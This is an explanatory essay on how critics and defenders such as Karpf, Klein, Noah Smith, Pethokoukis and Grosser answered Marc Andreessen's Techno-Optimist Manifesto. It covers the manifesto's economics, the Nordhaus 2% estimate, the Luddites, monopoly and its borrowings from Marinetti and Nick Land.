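# How critics and defenders answered Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto

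## What the manifesto says and how it argues

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* is an essay by the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen that praises technology, free markets and the fast development of artificial intelligence (AI). He published it on 16 October 2023 on the website of his investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, and in his Substack newsletter. He argues that growth is the source of everything good, that only technology can keep growth going, and that people who slow AI down cause deaths. He opposes ideas including "tech ethics", "trust and safety" (technology companies' work to prevent abuse, fraud and harm on their products) and "existential risk" (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects). Critics began to respond within a day, and defenders within the week.

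### Author and occasion

Andreessen, born in 1971, helped write the early web browser Mosaic while at the University of Illinois, then co-founded Netscape, which sold the first commercial browser. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which buys stakes in young technology companies, many of them in AI and cryptocurrency. The firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to a count by The Information that TIME cited. Andreessen therefore stood to gain if governments left AI alone, which is a reason to check his argument but doesn't make it wrong.

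Andreessen had written similar essays before. "Why Software Is Eating the World" came out in 2011, and "It's Time to Build", a call for new American infrastructure, in April 2020. The manifesto ends with the title of the second essay. Its direct forerunner is *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023. Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* that Andreessen told the technology analyst Ben Thompson he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" over AI had reached Washington.

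The June essay addresses five fears about AI. Andreessen dismissed the fear that AI will kill everyone, arguing that a program is mathematics and code with no wants of its own, and that those who warn of extinction offer no testable hypothesis. He answered the fear that harmful output will ruin society by arguing that restrictions on speech keep spreading once they exist. He argued that AI would not cause mass unemployment, because cheaper goods leave people with money to spend on new things that somebody has to make. He also argued that it would not concentrate wealth, because the owner of a technology earns most by selling it to everybody. He accepted the fifth fear, that AI will help bad people do bad things. He sorted the supporters of regulation into sincere "Baptists" and self-interested "Bootleggers", after the devout campaigners who wanted Prohibition and the illegal sellers of alcohol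 who profited from it, and he called the movement concerned with AI risk a cult. The tone is combative, but the essay states objections, replies to them and links to sources. The manifesto, published four months later, has almost no such replies or links.

### The argument in order

Andreessen opens by listing what "we are told" about technology, such as that it takes jobs, raises inequality and ruins the environment. He calls these claims lies. He begins his own case with growth, arguing that a society without it stagnates, turns to infighting and finally collapses, so "everything good is downstream of growth".

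Andreessen next argues by elimination that growth must come from technology. He lists three possible sources of growth: more people, more natural resources, and better technology. He rules out the first two because populations in rich countries are shrinking and the use of natural resources runs into physical and political limits. By technology he means new knowledge and new tools, which let people produce more from the same inputs, and he measures progress by productivity. He adds that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology created. He supports this claim with seven short examples instead of a proof, including the Green Revolution as the answer to starvation and vaccines as the answer to pandemics.

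Andreessen takes his main argument for free markets from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Knowledge of what people want and what things cost is scattered among buyers and sellers, and prices carry it between them, but a central planner cannot collect it. Andreessen adds that markets don't need benevolence, since each party trades for its own advantage. He also argues that the gains spread, citing the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create, while the other 98% goes to society as "social surplus", the value of a product beyond what its maker earns from it. He denies that machines will leave people without work, arguing that wages follow what a worker can produce, that technology raises that, and that human wants never run out.

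Andreessen says technology and markets together form the "techno-capital machine", a phrase he credits to the philosopher Nick Land. He argues that falling prices free up money, which creates demand, and that demand draws in new inventions, which make prices fall again. He wants people to drive this cycle deliberately, a policy he calls accelerationism. The word already had a following online through effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its members want companies to develop AI and other technology as fast as possible, and they mock their opponents as "decels". The movement's name does not appear in the manifesto, but the first entry in the manifesto's list of heroes is BasedBeffJezos, the account of the physicist Guillaume Verdon, one of the movement's founders.

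Andreessen presents AI as the strongest driver of progress, which he thinks depends on intelligence and energy. He calls AI a "universal problem solver" that can help with anything from developing new medicines to preventing road accidents. This leads to his most quoted claim, that slowing AI will cause deaths and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is "a form of murder".

Andreessen does not fully support that claim. He predicts that AI will prevent many deaths that now occur, and he assumes that delaying it will prevent none. He also treats anyone who delays a rescue as a killer, which may be fair to a man who holds back a lifeguard but is much less clearly fair to a legislator who orders a safety test. He does not discuss the difference. Pixel Envy's *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'* (2023), a post on a technology blog, challenges the assumption about delay.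 It points out that Andreessen counts the deaths that caution might cause but writes nothing comparable about deaths from a lack of oversight, such as those that self-driving cars have caused.

The remaining parts describe the future Andreessen wants. He would raise everyone to the energy use of the rich countries and then multiply the total by a thousand, using nuclear fission first and fusion later. Goods would become as cheap as pencils, and the Earth could hold 50 billion people. He insists that none of this is utopian, because he takes human beings as they are, and that techno-optimism is a "material philosophy, not a political philosophy". Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, rejected both disclaimers the day after the manifesto was published. Meyer is plainly right about politics, since Andreessen also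 condemns socialism and statism and calls for a militarily strong America. The charge of utopianism is more evenly balanced. Andreessen does not expect people to become better, only vastly richer, but most readers would not call a world in which as many prices as possible are "effectively zero" a modest hope.

### The enemies and the patron saints

In the section headed "The Enemy", Andreessen writes that society has suffered a "mass demoralization campaign" for six decades, and he lists twelve names for it. Four come from environmental politics: sustainability, the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, de-growth and the limits of growth. Stakeholder capitalism, social responsibility and ESG (environmental, social and governance standards for investment) come from business. The rest concern the control of risk: tech ethics, existential risk, trust and safety, risk management, and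 the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back a new technology until they understand its dangers. He calls the precautionary principle "deeply immoral" and blames it for the failure to build nuclear power on a large scale.

Andreessen softens the word "enemies" at the start by writing, "Our enemies are not bad people – but rather bad ideas." He blurs this distinction in the following paragraphs by attacking elites, who he says have a "nihilistic wish" for fewer people and more death, and experts, who he says play God with other people's lives. In his account, those who believe the bad ideas suffer from *ressentiment*, Friedrich Nietzsche's term for the bitterness of the weak, and techno-optimists must help them out of it. This diagnosis is gentler than calling them wicked, but it lets him explain why they disagree without answering their arguments.

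The text ends with 56 "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism", whom Andreessen recommends "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations". A large share are economists and writers on markets, including Adam Smith, David Ricardo, Hayek, Milton Friedman and Nordhaus. The list also includes scientists and engineers (Ada Lovelace, John von Neumann, Richard Feynman), three accounts on X, the artist Andy Warhol, and John Galt, a character in a novel by Ayn Rand. The inclusion of Land and F. T. Marinetti, the founder of Italian Futurism, drew separate criticism. The list does little as a substitute for citations, because a reader who doubts a particular sentence can't tell which of the 56 to read. Some of them also disagree with one another about matters Andreessen treats as settled. Brad DeLong, for example, is an economist much friendlier to government than Hayek was.

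### Is it a creed?

The most common early complaint was about the manifesto's style. In *Marc Andreessen just dropped a 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'*, written for the business magazine Fortune on the day of publication, Jones (2023) counted 113 uses of "We believe" in the manifesto and said its frequent line breaks made it look like a poem. A month later, the political scientist Henry Farrell repeated the count and, in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet* (2023), called the text an "apostolic credo" for a religion of progress.

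Paris Marx, a critic of the technology industry who writes the newsletter Disconnect, made this case most fully. Paris Marx argues that Andreessen gives no facts and figures because he wants the public to put its faith in technology investors and founders, and so accept their power, rather than be persuaded by evidence. Paris Marx draws on the historian David Noble, whose 1997 book *The Religion of Technology* traced how engineering has long been bound up with Christian hopes of salvation. Noble also argued that people who hold this faith see a request to weigh technology's drawbacks against its benefits as irreverent, and so feel no need to answer it.

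Jag Bhalla and Nathan J. Robinson's *'Techno-Optimism' is Not Something You Should Believe In*, published in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs on 20 October 2023, accuses Andreessen of a blind faith that justifies elite power. In a passage that the Genetic Literacy Project reprinted, they call the manifesto a "religious catechism" and say he only asserts, without proving, that human wants are infinite and that technology can solve every material problem.

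On 17 October, the artist Ben Grosser answered *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) with a redacted version that blanked out most of Andreessen's words and left the rest in place. The part on technology is reduced to little besides "growth" and "more", over and over. Only the heading remains of the list of patron saints. Grosser kept a fairly long part of the legal disclaimer under the essay, in which a16z warns readers not to rely on its posts when they invest, and what remains repeats the word "investments". In *Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto as Redaction Poetry*, he explained that he did this instead of writing a point-by-point critique. He later redacted essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. In *Zuckerberg's The Future is for Everyone as Redaction Poetry*, he argued that the method is more effective than rebuttal because the repeated words expose an author's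 obsessions.

Grosser's poem works as a display of repetition, but it is an unreliable guide to what Andreessen believes because some of its sharpest lines depend on a missing negative. Andreessen wrote that markets are "generative, not exploitative"; the poem has "markets are exploitative". He wrote that energy "need not expand to the detriment of the natural environment", and Grosser removed the "need not". The poem also has him call wealth, fame and revenge fine as motives, but omits that he ranks the satisfaction of building things above them.

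The complaint may prove little, because manifestos seldom argue from evidence. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels put a theory of all history into a pamphlet in 1848 and cited hardly any sources. The principles that Mitchell Baker wrote in 2007 for the Mozilla Foundation, a descendant of Netscape, are a bare list. People write such texts to rally those who already half agree. Andreessen also adopts the religious manner openly, announcing that he is "here to bring the good news" and calling his authorities saints. Max Olson, an admirer, shared Andreessen's Substack copy, saying that it closely matched his own beliefs, and wondered whether the ideology was turning into a religion.

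The manifesto does give reasons for its claims about growth and markets, though briefly, and Andreessen had made his case on jobs at more length in a June essay. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who covered a copy of that essay with hostile notes, conceded that the page on jobs addressed the question, "sometimes effectively". But he also noted that on extinction Andreessen promised to weigh the arguments on their merits and then mostly called people names.

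A narrower criticism still holds. The manifesto is full of factual claims, and Andreessen presents several of them as proved. He ends the passage on Nordhaus with "QED", and says that 300 years of history prove that technology raises wages. Having claimed proof, he can't defend these statements by saying that a manifesto is meant to be read differently. His position on AI has also changed since June. In the earlier essay he admitted that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, but the manifesto lists no dangers from AI and treats worry about them as a symptom. That change is a better reason to call the manifesto a "creed" than the number of times he wrote "We believe".

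Some readers defended the manifesto's style. The economics writer Noah Smith endorsed the manifesto the week it appeared. In Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, he welcomed an "uncompromising blast" after the gloom of the 2010s, although he restated the idea in his own terms because Andreessen's did not quite fit. The blogger Kevin Drum, at Jabberwocking, suspected he would more or less agree with a toned-down version, but admitted that the triumphal language had kept him from reading the manifesto.

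Journalists were the first to reply to the manifesto. Fortune (2023) ran three pieces within two days: Jones's report on the afternoon of 16 October, Meyer's rebuttal the next morning, and a third that compared the style to Milton on acid. By 18 October the artists and theorists of nettime, a mailing list for criticism of the internet, had a thread called "Against techno-optimism", to which Rawlins (2023) and Grosser contributed. Technology executives, among them Tobias Lütke of Shopify and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, praised the text. Andreessen and his partner answered listeners' questions about it on 21 October in Horowitz and Andreessen's *Why It's Time to Be A Techno-Optimist* (2023), an episode that a16z re-aired on 1 January 2026. Do the Math's *Our Ugly Magnificence* (2023) attacked the manifesto from an ecological standpoint on 24 October, though its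 author had given up on it early, calling it "a delusional toddler tantrum". Scholars such as Farrell and the political scientist Dave Karpf discussed its ideas and history. People who work on AI safety and AI ethics, two groups that often quarrel, both objected to their fields being on the manifesto's list of enemies.

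## The dispute over its economics and its history of technology

Dave Karpf, a political scientist then writing a book on the history of predictions about the digital future, gave the fullest reply to Andreessen's account of progress. Karpf (2023) argued in *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?* that Andreessen was reviving the optimism of the 1990s, which had already guided Silicon Valley for thirty years with poor results. He also argued that people can steer technology as well as speed it up, and that public money built much of the industry Andreessen credits to free markets. Other writers argued about the economics, especially who gains from a new invention.

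### A revival of the 1990s

Karpf had been reading back issues of WIRED, the technology magazine that started in 1993. He says its founding editor, Louis Rossetto, and writers such as Kevin Kelly and Stewart Brand preached much the same message as Andreessen, that engineers and markets would solve the world's problems if pessimists stopped holding them back. In 1995, the English media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron named this mixture of libertarian politics and faith in technology the "Californian Ideology".

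Andreessen's list of patron saints supports Karpf here. It includes Rossetto, Kelly and Brand, as well as George Gilder, whom Karpf names with Rossetto as an influential voice of 1994. Rossetto (2018) was still making the argument in *Fight The Dour*, which called for "militant optimism" and restated WIRED's founding premise that the people creating and using new technology were the most powerful on the planet. The magazine treated such people warmly. Karpf's *That old WIRED ideology* describes its friendly 1994 interview with the cable television executive John Malone, two weeks after his planned $33 billion merger with Bell Atlantic fell through. Critics complained of WIRED's boosterism early on, according to the Tow Center's history of technology reporting, *Optimism or Boosterism?*

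The manifesto's likeness to WIRED is limited. Four names out of 56 is a small share, and most of the others have little to do with the magazine. Rossetto thought the state and politics were obsolete, while Andreessen wants a militarily strong America. Fortune (2026) describes the manifesto as perhaps the best statement of a "new version" of techno-optimism, which rose after the pandemic broke up Silicon Valley's earlier political consensus. Andreessen took his mood from the 1990s, but several of his targets are newer, including "trust and safety", a field in which hardly anybody worked in 1993.

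Karpf finds it odd that Andreessen presents this outlook as a rebellion. "Who is lying to us, Marc?" he asks, noting that Andreessen has served on Facebook's board and that journalists have celebrated him for thirty years. Karpf says that over that time the United States stopped regulating technology monopolies and cut taxes for the wealthy. Public anger at the big platforms in the late 2010s, he adds, changed little.

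This argument is convincing about software but less so about nuclear power, which American regulators have always overseen. Nuclear power is Andreessen's main example of a technology that fear has held back, so the two men are partly describing different industries.

Karpf says the optimists of the 1990s promised that technology would fix the environment and that growth would make everyone richer. But he says climate trends lie "somewhere between bad and cataclysmic", despite recent progress in clean energy, and the United States now has its largest wealth gap since the 1920s. He also criticizes Andreessen's own firm, a16z, which promoted "Web3", a planned internet built on cryptocurrency, in the three years before the manifesto. Karpf says small investors lost their life savings in schemes the firm was pushing. Andreessen never mentions cryptocurrency in the manifesto, although his firm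 had invested heavily in it. That omission fits Karpf's complaint that Andreessen wants the public to judge technology investors by their ambitions and ignore their record.

Karpf shows that the promises failed, but he doesn't show that optimism caused the failure. Governments had other reasons for cutting taxes, and emissions might have risen just as fast under less optimistic leaders. His evidence does count against Andreessen's claim that more technology can solve any material problem. A problem that technology could solve may still go unsolved for decades because nobody with the means to solve it has enough reason to.

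### Speed, direction and public money

"Technology isn't a dial," Karpf writes. He accepts that historians can estimate how fast technology has advanced, and cites *Slouching Towards Utopia* by Brad DeLong, another of the manifesto's patron saints. But he says people also influence which technologies get built and in what form. How AI develops will depend on whether the largest profits come from weapons or laboratory science, and on whether government agencies must check a system for bias before using it. Anyone who really wanted fast AI, he suggests, would spend public money on chip factories, and could do so while protecting copyright and patients' privacy.

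If Karpf is right, Andreessen's claim that slowing AI amounts to murder is much weaker, because a law that delays a system for screening job applicants needn't delay one for designing drugs. Andreessen could reply, following Hayek, that somebody has to choose technology's direction and that officials know less than buyers and sellers do. Karpf barely addresses that problem. He calls Andreessen's idea of the market a "childlike fantasy" and turns to history.

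Karpf's history is strong, though. Government spending during the space race helped build Silicon Valley, changes to tax policy in the 1970s gave rise to venture capital, and Tesla depended on California's emissions trading scheme. Karpf could also have cited Andreessen's own work on Mosaic, which he did at a federally funded supercomputing centre at a public university. Doug Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and is one of the manifesto's "patron saints", did much of his work with money from the Pentagon and NASA.

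Karpf wants to replace optimism with what he calls technological pragmatism. He had set out the idea eight months earlier, taking it from a 2005 essay by the communications scholar James Carey. A pragmatist asks what a technology can do now, how existing institutions and sources of money are likely to shape its use, and who could change that and how. Karpf thinks optimism shields wealthy people by stopping the public from asking these questions. He describes trust and safety staff as pragmatists whom Andreessen has mistaken for pessimists, since their job is to find out how people misuse a product and then do something about it.

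Pragmatism can be a starting point for an argument, but it won't settle many. Karpf says there are "a ton of good, non-ideological reasons" why nuclear power isn't practical soon, but he doesn't list them. Brand, whom Karpf counts among the optimists, supported nuclear power in what he called an "eco-pragmatist manifesto" in 2009. Karpf disputes Brand's right to call himself a pragmatist, but both men say they are looking at the facts.

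### The Luddites

Andreessen writes that the cycle of markets and invention has run for centuries "despite continuous howling from Communists and Luddites". The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s, and their name has become an insult for anyone who fears new technology. The journalist Brian Merchant published a history of them, *Blood in the Machine*, weeks before the manifesto. In an interview for a 99% Invisible podcast episode of the same name, he recalled that people called him and his colleagues Luddites whenever they reported something critical about technology.

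Merchant presents the Luddites as a labour movement. In a review of the book, Karpf explains that they were skilled workers with a history of adopting new tools. They objected to machines that let factory owners replace them with children and sell cheaper, worse cloth. They asked for fair wages, protection for their trade and a share of the profits from the new machines. Unions were illegal and the government ignored these demands, so the Luddites broke the machines. Soldiers put down the revolt after about fifteen months, and the authorities hanged many of the participants. Parliament repealed the ban on unions in 1824. Karpf says specialists find little to dispute in this history, and that Merchant's contribution was to use it to challenge the usual story of progress.

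Merchant also commented on the manifesto directly, in 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"*. He contrasted "the cartoon Luddites of Andreessen and his cohort" with the real Luddites, who he said were protesting the first industrial capitalists' use of technology "as a form of control". Similarly, he said, most people today don't want Google to disappear, but they do want more say over how technology affects their lives and an end to the worst monopoly and labour abuses.

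This history weakens Andreessen's claim that the past 300 years prove technology pushes wages up, though it doesn't refute his claim that machines raise living standards in the long run. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages grew much faster after that, but a weaver who lost his trade in 1812 would have had to wait most of a lifetime for that growth, so he could have been right to fear for his own prospects even if Andreessen is right about the long run.

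In the Washington Free Beacon's *Learning From the Luddites*, a reviewer sees a contradiction in how Andreessen and others describe technological progress: they call it unstoppable, yet say people have a duty to welcome it. The reviewer argues that the Luddites' defeat counts against the idea that resistance is pointless, because the government would hardly have needed an army to defend something nobody could stop.

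### Who gets the other 98%

Andreessen's main evidence that the gains from technology spread widely is Nordhaus's 2% estimate, from the 2004 working paper "Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy". The paper covers American nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001. Nordhaus compared productivity growth with profits and concluded that innovators kept 2.2% of the total gain. He estimated that they capture about 7% at first, and that this share shrinks by about a fifth each year as rivals catch up.

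In *What a Bargain!* (Cafe Hayek, 2004), the economist Don Boudreaux expressed this as society paying innovators $2.20 for every $100 of benefit. He wondered why they work for so little, and relayed Nordhaus's suggestion that they may be too optimistic.

Suppose an innovation is worth $100 to society above the cost of producing it. The innovator keeps $2.20 and other people receive $97.80, a ratio of about 44 to 1, which Andreessen rounds up to 50 to 1. Nordhaus concluded that most of the gain goes to consumers, mainly through lower prices. But a consumer is anybody who buys the product. Poor families may receive most of the gain from a cheap water filter but will not from a faster private jet, so the 2.2% average does not show how much of the gain reaches them.

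Some people can also lose when society gains overall. If a new loom saves buyers of cloth $130 and costs weavers $32.20 in lost income, society apart from the inventor is still $97.80 better off, but the weavers are worse off and will not see the invention as philanthropy.

The estimate also leaves out unpriced harms. Nordhaus worked from productivity and profits, and neither falls when a factory pollutes a river that no one owns. If an innovation has a measured value of $100 but its pollution costs people downstream $40, it is worth $60 to society. If the pollution costs them $120, society is $20 worse off, and the innovator still earns $2.20. Innovations can also have unpriced benefits, such as the protection a vaccinated person gives to neighbours, so Andreessen can't tell from the 2% figure whether the true total is above or below $100.

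Climate change is the largest case of an unpriced harm. Andreessen says markets and the environment do not inherently conflict, and points out that American carbon emissions per person are lower than they were a century ago. But the country's population has about tripled since then, and the effect on the climate depends on total emissions.

Nordhaus's data also stop in 2001, before Facebook existed, so they can't show whether today's large platforms keep 2% of the value they create or much more.

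Even if the 98% figure still holds, it may not support Andreessen's politics. He reads it as proof of how much markets benefit society, but Noah Smith, who endorsed the manifesto, sees it as a reason why markets alone produce too little innovation. Smith explains in Noahpinion that when most of the benefit of a discovery goes to people who didn't pay for it, too few people will try to make discoveries. Economists call such a benefit a positive externality, and the usual remedies for the shortfall are patents, tax credits and government research.

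### Whether markets prevent monopolies

The 2.2% figure depends on rivals being able to copy an innovation, so it matters whether Andreessen is right that "Markets prevent monopolies and cartels". Karpf took that claim as evidence that Andreessen "doesn't read any actual economists".

If many firms can copy the $100 innovation, they compete until the price is close to the cost, and buyers get nearly all of the $100. If only one firm can sell it, that firm will charge more. In the simplest textbook case, where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises and each unit costs the same to make, the seller gets $50 and buyers get $25. The remaining $25 is lost because some people who would have paid more than the product costs to make go without it.

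Andreessen argues that the $50 profit will attract competitors, who will bring the price down. This often happens, but sometimes competitors have no way into the market. A new social network is of little use to people whose friends are all on the old one, and a dominant firm can buy a rival before it grows. Adam Smith, whom Andreessen quotes on the self-interest of butchers and bakers, warned in the same book that people in the same trade seldom meet without conspiring to raise prices.

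Andreessen lost out in such a market when Microsoft used its control of Windows to push aside the browser made by Netscape, which he co-founded. The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998, and an appeals court ruled in 2001 that the company had broken the law to protect its monopoly. Microsoft's own browser later lost to Firefox and Chrome, so competition eventually arrived, but too late for Netscape. Markets can wear down monopolies over time, which is a weaker claim than Andreessen's.

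### The reply from textbook economics

Journalists were harsher and less careful than Karpf. Lucas Ropek, in Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen Is Wrong About Everything*, called the manifesto "a big apology for unrestrained capitalism". He said that unfettered capitalism doesn't make prices fall, that the Pentagon and state-funded universities created most of the internet, and that no evidence ties productivity growth to wage growth. He also suggested that techno-optimism makes more sense as marketing, since Silicon Valley has used utopian language to promote each new wave of products and was now looking for buyers for AI.

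James Pethokoukis, a policy writer whose book in praise of growth had come out two weeks before the manifesto, responded in Faster, Please with *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*. He named three pieces as typical of the attacks: Ropek's, Jemima Kelly's in the Financial Times, and TechCrunch's "When was the last time Marc Andreessen talked to a poor person?", by Amanda Silberling, Dominic-Madori Davis and Kyle Wiggers. He said all three made a "cartoonish" charge of blind faith in markets and technology, and failed to understand why most people used to be poor and no longer are.

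Pethokoukis bases his reply on the standard theory of growth. Giving each worker a computer raises output a lot, but giving each a second one adds much less. A country therefore can't keep growing just by adding equipment or labour, and needs better technology. To show that this isn't a libertarian idea, he quotes the liberal economist Paul Krugman, who wrote that in the long run productivity is "almost everything".

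Pay for typical American workers has grown more slowly than productivity since the 1970s, but Ropek was wrong to treat the two as unconnected. No country has become rich without large gains in productivity. Ropek also misread Andreessen as saying that private companies are better at delivering public services such as research and welfare, and attacked him for it. Andreessen wrote that markets create the wealth that pays for these services.

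Pethokoukis has less to say about the other objections. The growth theory he cites explains why total output rises. He adds that higher incomes "for everyone" follow over the long run, but that depends on who owns the machines, how easily workers can change jobs and what governments do. He quotes Carl Benedikt Frey's *The Technology Trap* on the damage done by resistance to new machines, although Frey also argues there that the Luddites had good reason to resist. Pethokoukis's reply doesn't address monopoly, pollution or the direction of research. He largely agrees with the critics on public money, saying government should pay for the speculative research that businesses tend to avoid. Karpf, whose essay he doesn't mention, wanted to make the National Science Foundation five times larger.

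The political scientist Daniel Drezner wrote in *Regarding "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"* that "an awful lot" of the manifesto is true, "albeit not new". His examples were the link between technology and productivity and the link between technology and national power, which he said writers on foreign policy have been making for a century. He thought it a mistake for critics to shout that everything in the text was wrong, but he also said Andreessen got a few obvious things wrong. That assessment seems fair to both sides, because Pethokoukis defends the familiar parts of the manifesto and Karpf mostly attacks the parts where Andreessen goes further than economists do.

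### An endorsement with reservations

Smith is the most useful of the manifesto's defenders because he says where he disagrees. He believes, with reservations, both that many useful inventions remain to be found and that inventions make life better. But he thinks new discoveries have probably become more expensive to make, and that China's use of digital surveillance seriously challenges the idea that technology sets people free. Unlike people who expect progress whatever anyone does, he thinks it depends on good policy. This is close to Karpf's pragmatism, though Karpf would add that optimism itself makes good policy less likely.

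Smith then removes several items from Andreessen's list of enemies, including statism. He says it is hard to think of a major breakthrough that didn't involve both government and private business, citing the Covid vaccines, nuclear power and the Human Genome Project. He is equally critical of people who credit government alone, as Ropek comes close to doing.

Another is bureaucracy. Smith's example is the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law that lets citizens delay building projects in court for years, even when the projects comply with every other environmental law. He wants competent officials to check projects and approve them quickly. On his account, a country may need a stronger bureaucracy to build faster.

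Smith also defends some monopolies, which puts him at odds with Andreessen and with most of Andreessen's critics. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, invented the transistor, and Google's researchers did much of the early work behind generative AI. Smith argues that these companies' large profits let them afford research that would benefit others most. The Bell Labs example also shows the value of regulation, since the telephone company licensed the transistor to other firms while under pressure from antitrust officials.

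Smith's last disagreement with Andreessen is over sustainability. He imagines a small group of people who live on fruit and whose discarded seeds grow into new trees. They learn to cook the seeds, which gives them more to eat, until the old trees die and there are no new ones. They could stop cooking seeds, but Smith thinks it would be better to learn to plant an orchard, so they can eat some seeds and sow the rest. He sees the move from fossil fuels to solar power, and eventually fusion, the same way. Andreessen also wants more technology to solve environmental problems, but he says "sustainability" is one of the names used for a campaign against life. Smith thinks people who want technological progress to last should want sustainability too.

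## The charge that it echoes Futurism and reactionary thought

Smith objected to some of the names on Andreessen's list of enemies, while other readers objected to Andreessen's heroes, above all F. T. Marinetti, who helped to found Italian fascism, and Nick Land, a philosopher who has argued against democracy. Critics often treat three charges as one: that Andreessen copied a fascist's style, that he shares reactionary ideas about modern society, and that he wants less democracy. Each charge needs its own evidence, because someone who quotes Marinetti may still support democracy.

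### The sentence from Marinetti

In the part titled "Becoming Technological Supermen", Andreessen paraphrases what he calls "a manifesto of a different time and place". This is the *Manifesto of Futurism*, which the Italian poet Marinetti published in 1909 to launch an art movement devoted to speed, machines and violence. Andreessen paraphrases the seventh of its eleven points, which in one English translation includes the line "Poetry must be a violent assault on the forces of the unknown". His version of the line is identical except that it replaces "Poetry" with "Technology".

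Replacing "poetry" with "technology" makes the sentence more alarming, because a machine can do real damage, whereas Marinetti's assault was a figure of speech. But the target is still the unknown, not other people, and Andreessen left out the worst of the original. Two points later, Marinetti glorified war as "the world's only hygiene" and called for scorn for women, and he then proposed demolishing museums and libraries.

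Marinetti founded a Futurist political party in 1918. In March 1919 he attended the Milan meeting where Benito Mussolini started the Fasci di Combattimento, which became the National Fascist Party two years later. The group's programme, now known as the Fascist Manifesto, came out that June. Historians usually name the syndicalist Alceste De Ambris as its co-author, though LaFrance (2024) calls it Marinetti's in the Atlantic essay *The Despots of Silicon Valley*. It was more left-wing than its name suggests, demanding votes for women, an eight-hour day and a heavy tax on capital. Marinetti left in 1920, when he thought the Fascists were making peace with the monarchy and the Church. He soon returned, signed a manifesto of Fascist intellectuals in 1925 and joined Mussolini's Royal Academy in 1929. He opposed the regime's antisemitic campaign against modern art in 1938, but he supported Mussolini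 until his own death in 1944.

In *The ugly manifesto behind the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto"*, the technology blogger Joey de Villa compares Andreessen's text with Marinetti's Futurist manifesto. He argues that Andreessen borrowed Marinetti's form as well as his sentence, since both men wrote in short declarations with a paragraph to each. De Villa would replace "optimist" in the title with "fascist". To support this, he identifies eight features from the novelist Umberto Eco's list of the features of fascism that fit Futurism, including a cult of action and contempt for the weak. But he applies the list only to Futurism, not to Andreessen's text. He also concedes that Futurists despised the past, while fascists revered it.

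Writers with different politics have used the Futurist style. Vladimir Mayakovsky, the best-known Russian Futurist, wrote in much the same manner for the Bolsheviks. LaFrance, who criticizes Andreessen harshly, calls the manifesto extremist but says it is "not a fascist document". She adds that Futurism need not have turned into fascism. Andreessen knew whom he was quoting, because Marinetti's full name is among the manifesto's patron saints. He didn't say what he admired in Marinetti, so it was reasonable for readers to ask.

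### What Andreessen took from Nick Land

Land is an English philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) traces accelerationism to his work. In a 1993 essay, he described the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that builds itself from its enemy's resources. In his account, people do not steer this process, which he conceded "can seem a little inhuman", and he did not expect them to benefit from it.

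Land later became a leading writer of neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement that he named the "Dark Enlightenment". He developed the ideas of Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug. Yarvin wants a state to work like a company, run by a chief executive who holds full power and does not answer to voters.

Andreessen took the "techno-capital machine" from Land but rejected his conclusion. In the manifesto, people drive the machine, which "works for us" and may be the most "pro-human thing there is". A reader who knew Land only through Andreessen would badly misunderstand Land's views. Andreessen asserts that the machine serves people but gives no argument for why a process driven by competition would keep serving them once it could do without them, a question Land's work raises.

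Andreessen may also have drawn on Land's idea of "hyperstition", although he doesn't use the word. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) quotes Land's definition of it as a science of "self-fulfilling prophecies". Land thought capitalism was especially open to such prophecies because confidence stimulates an economy. That would be one reason for an investor to treat optimism as a duty, since a start-up that enough people believe in can raise the money to make their belief come true.

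The manifesto mentions neither Yarvin nor his plan for government. Its only links to neoreaction are Land's name, one of 56 it lists, and a phrase from his earlier work. These don't show that Andreessen held neoreactionary views in 2023.

### Reactionary futurism

In *The Reactionary Futurism of Marc Andreessen*, the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein (2023) based his criticism on what Andreessen wrote about modern society. He thought the manifesto was distinctive because it combined a reactionary's gloom about the present with a futurist's hopes for tomorrow, not because of its views on technology, which he called "crude".

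A reactionary believes society has declined and wants to recover something it has lost. The manifesto contains plenty of this thinking. Andreessen writes that people "properly glorified" technology for hundreds of years "until recently". He dates the decline to a campaign that began six decades ago, and says institutions that once sought the truth are now corrupt. He ends his list of enemies with a long quotation from Friedrich Nietzsche about the Last Man, a comfortable creature who no longer strives for anything. Klein concludes that Andreessen "yearns for a kind of person, not just a kind of technology".

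Other passages don't fit Klein's label. Andreessen counts "blind deference to tradition" and gerontocracy, or rule by the old, among his enemies. He also says that in 2019 the world had more jobs, higher wages and better living standards than ever before. He thinks people have lost their nerve while growing richer, so the label suits his view of culture much better than his view of the economy.

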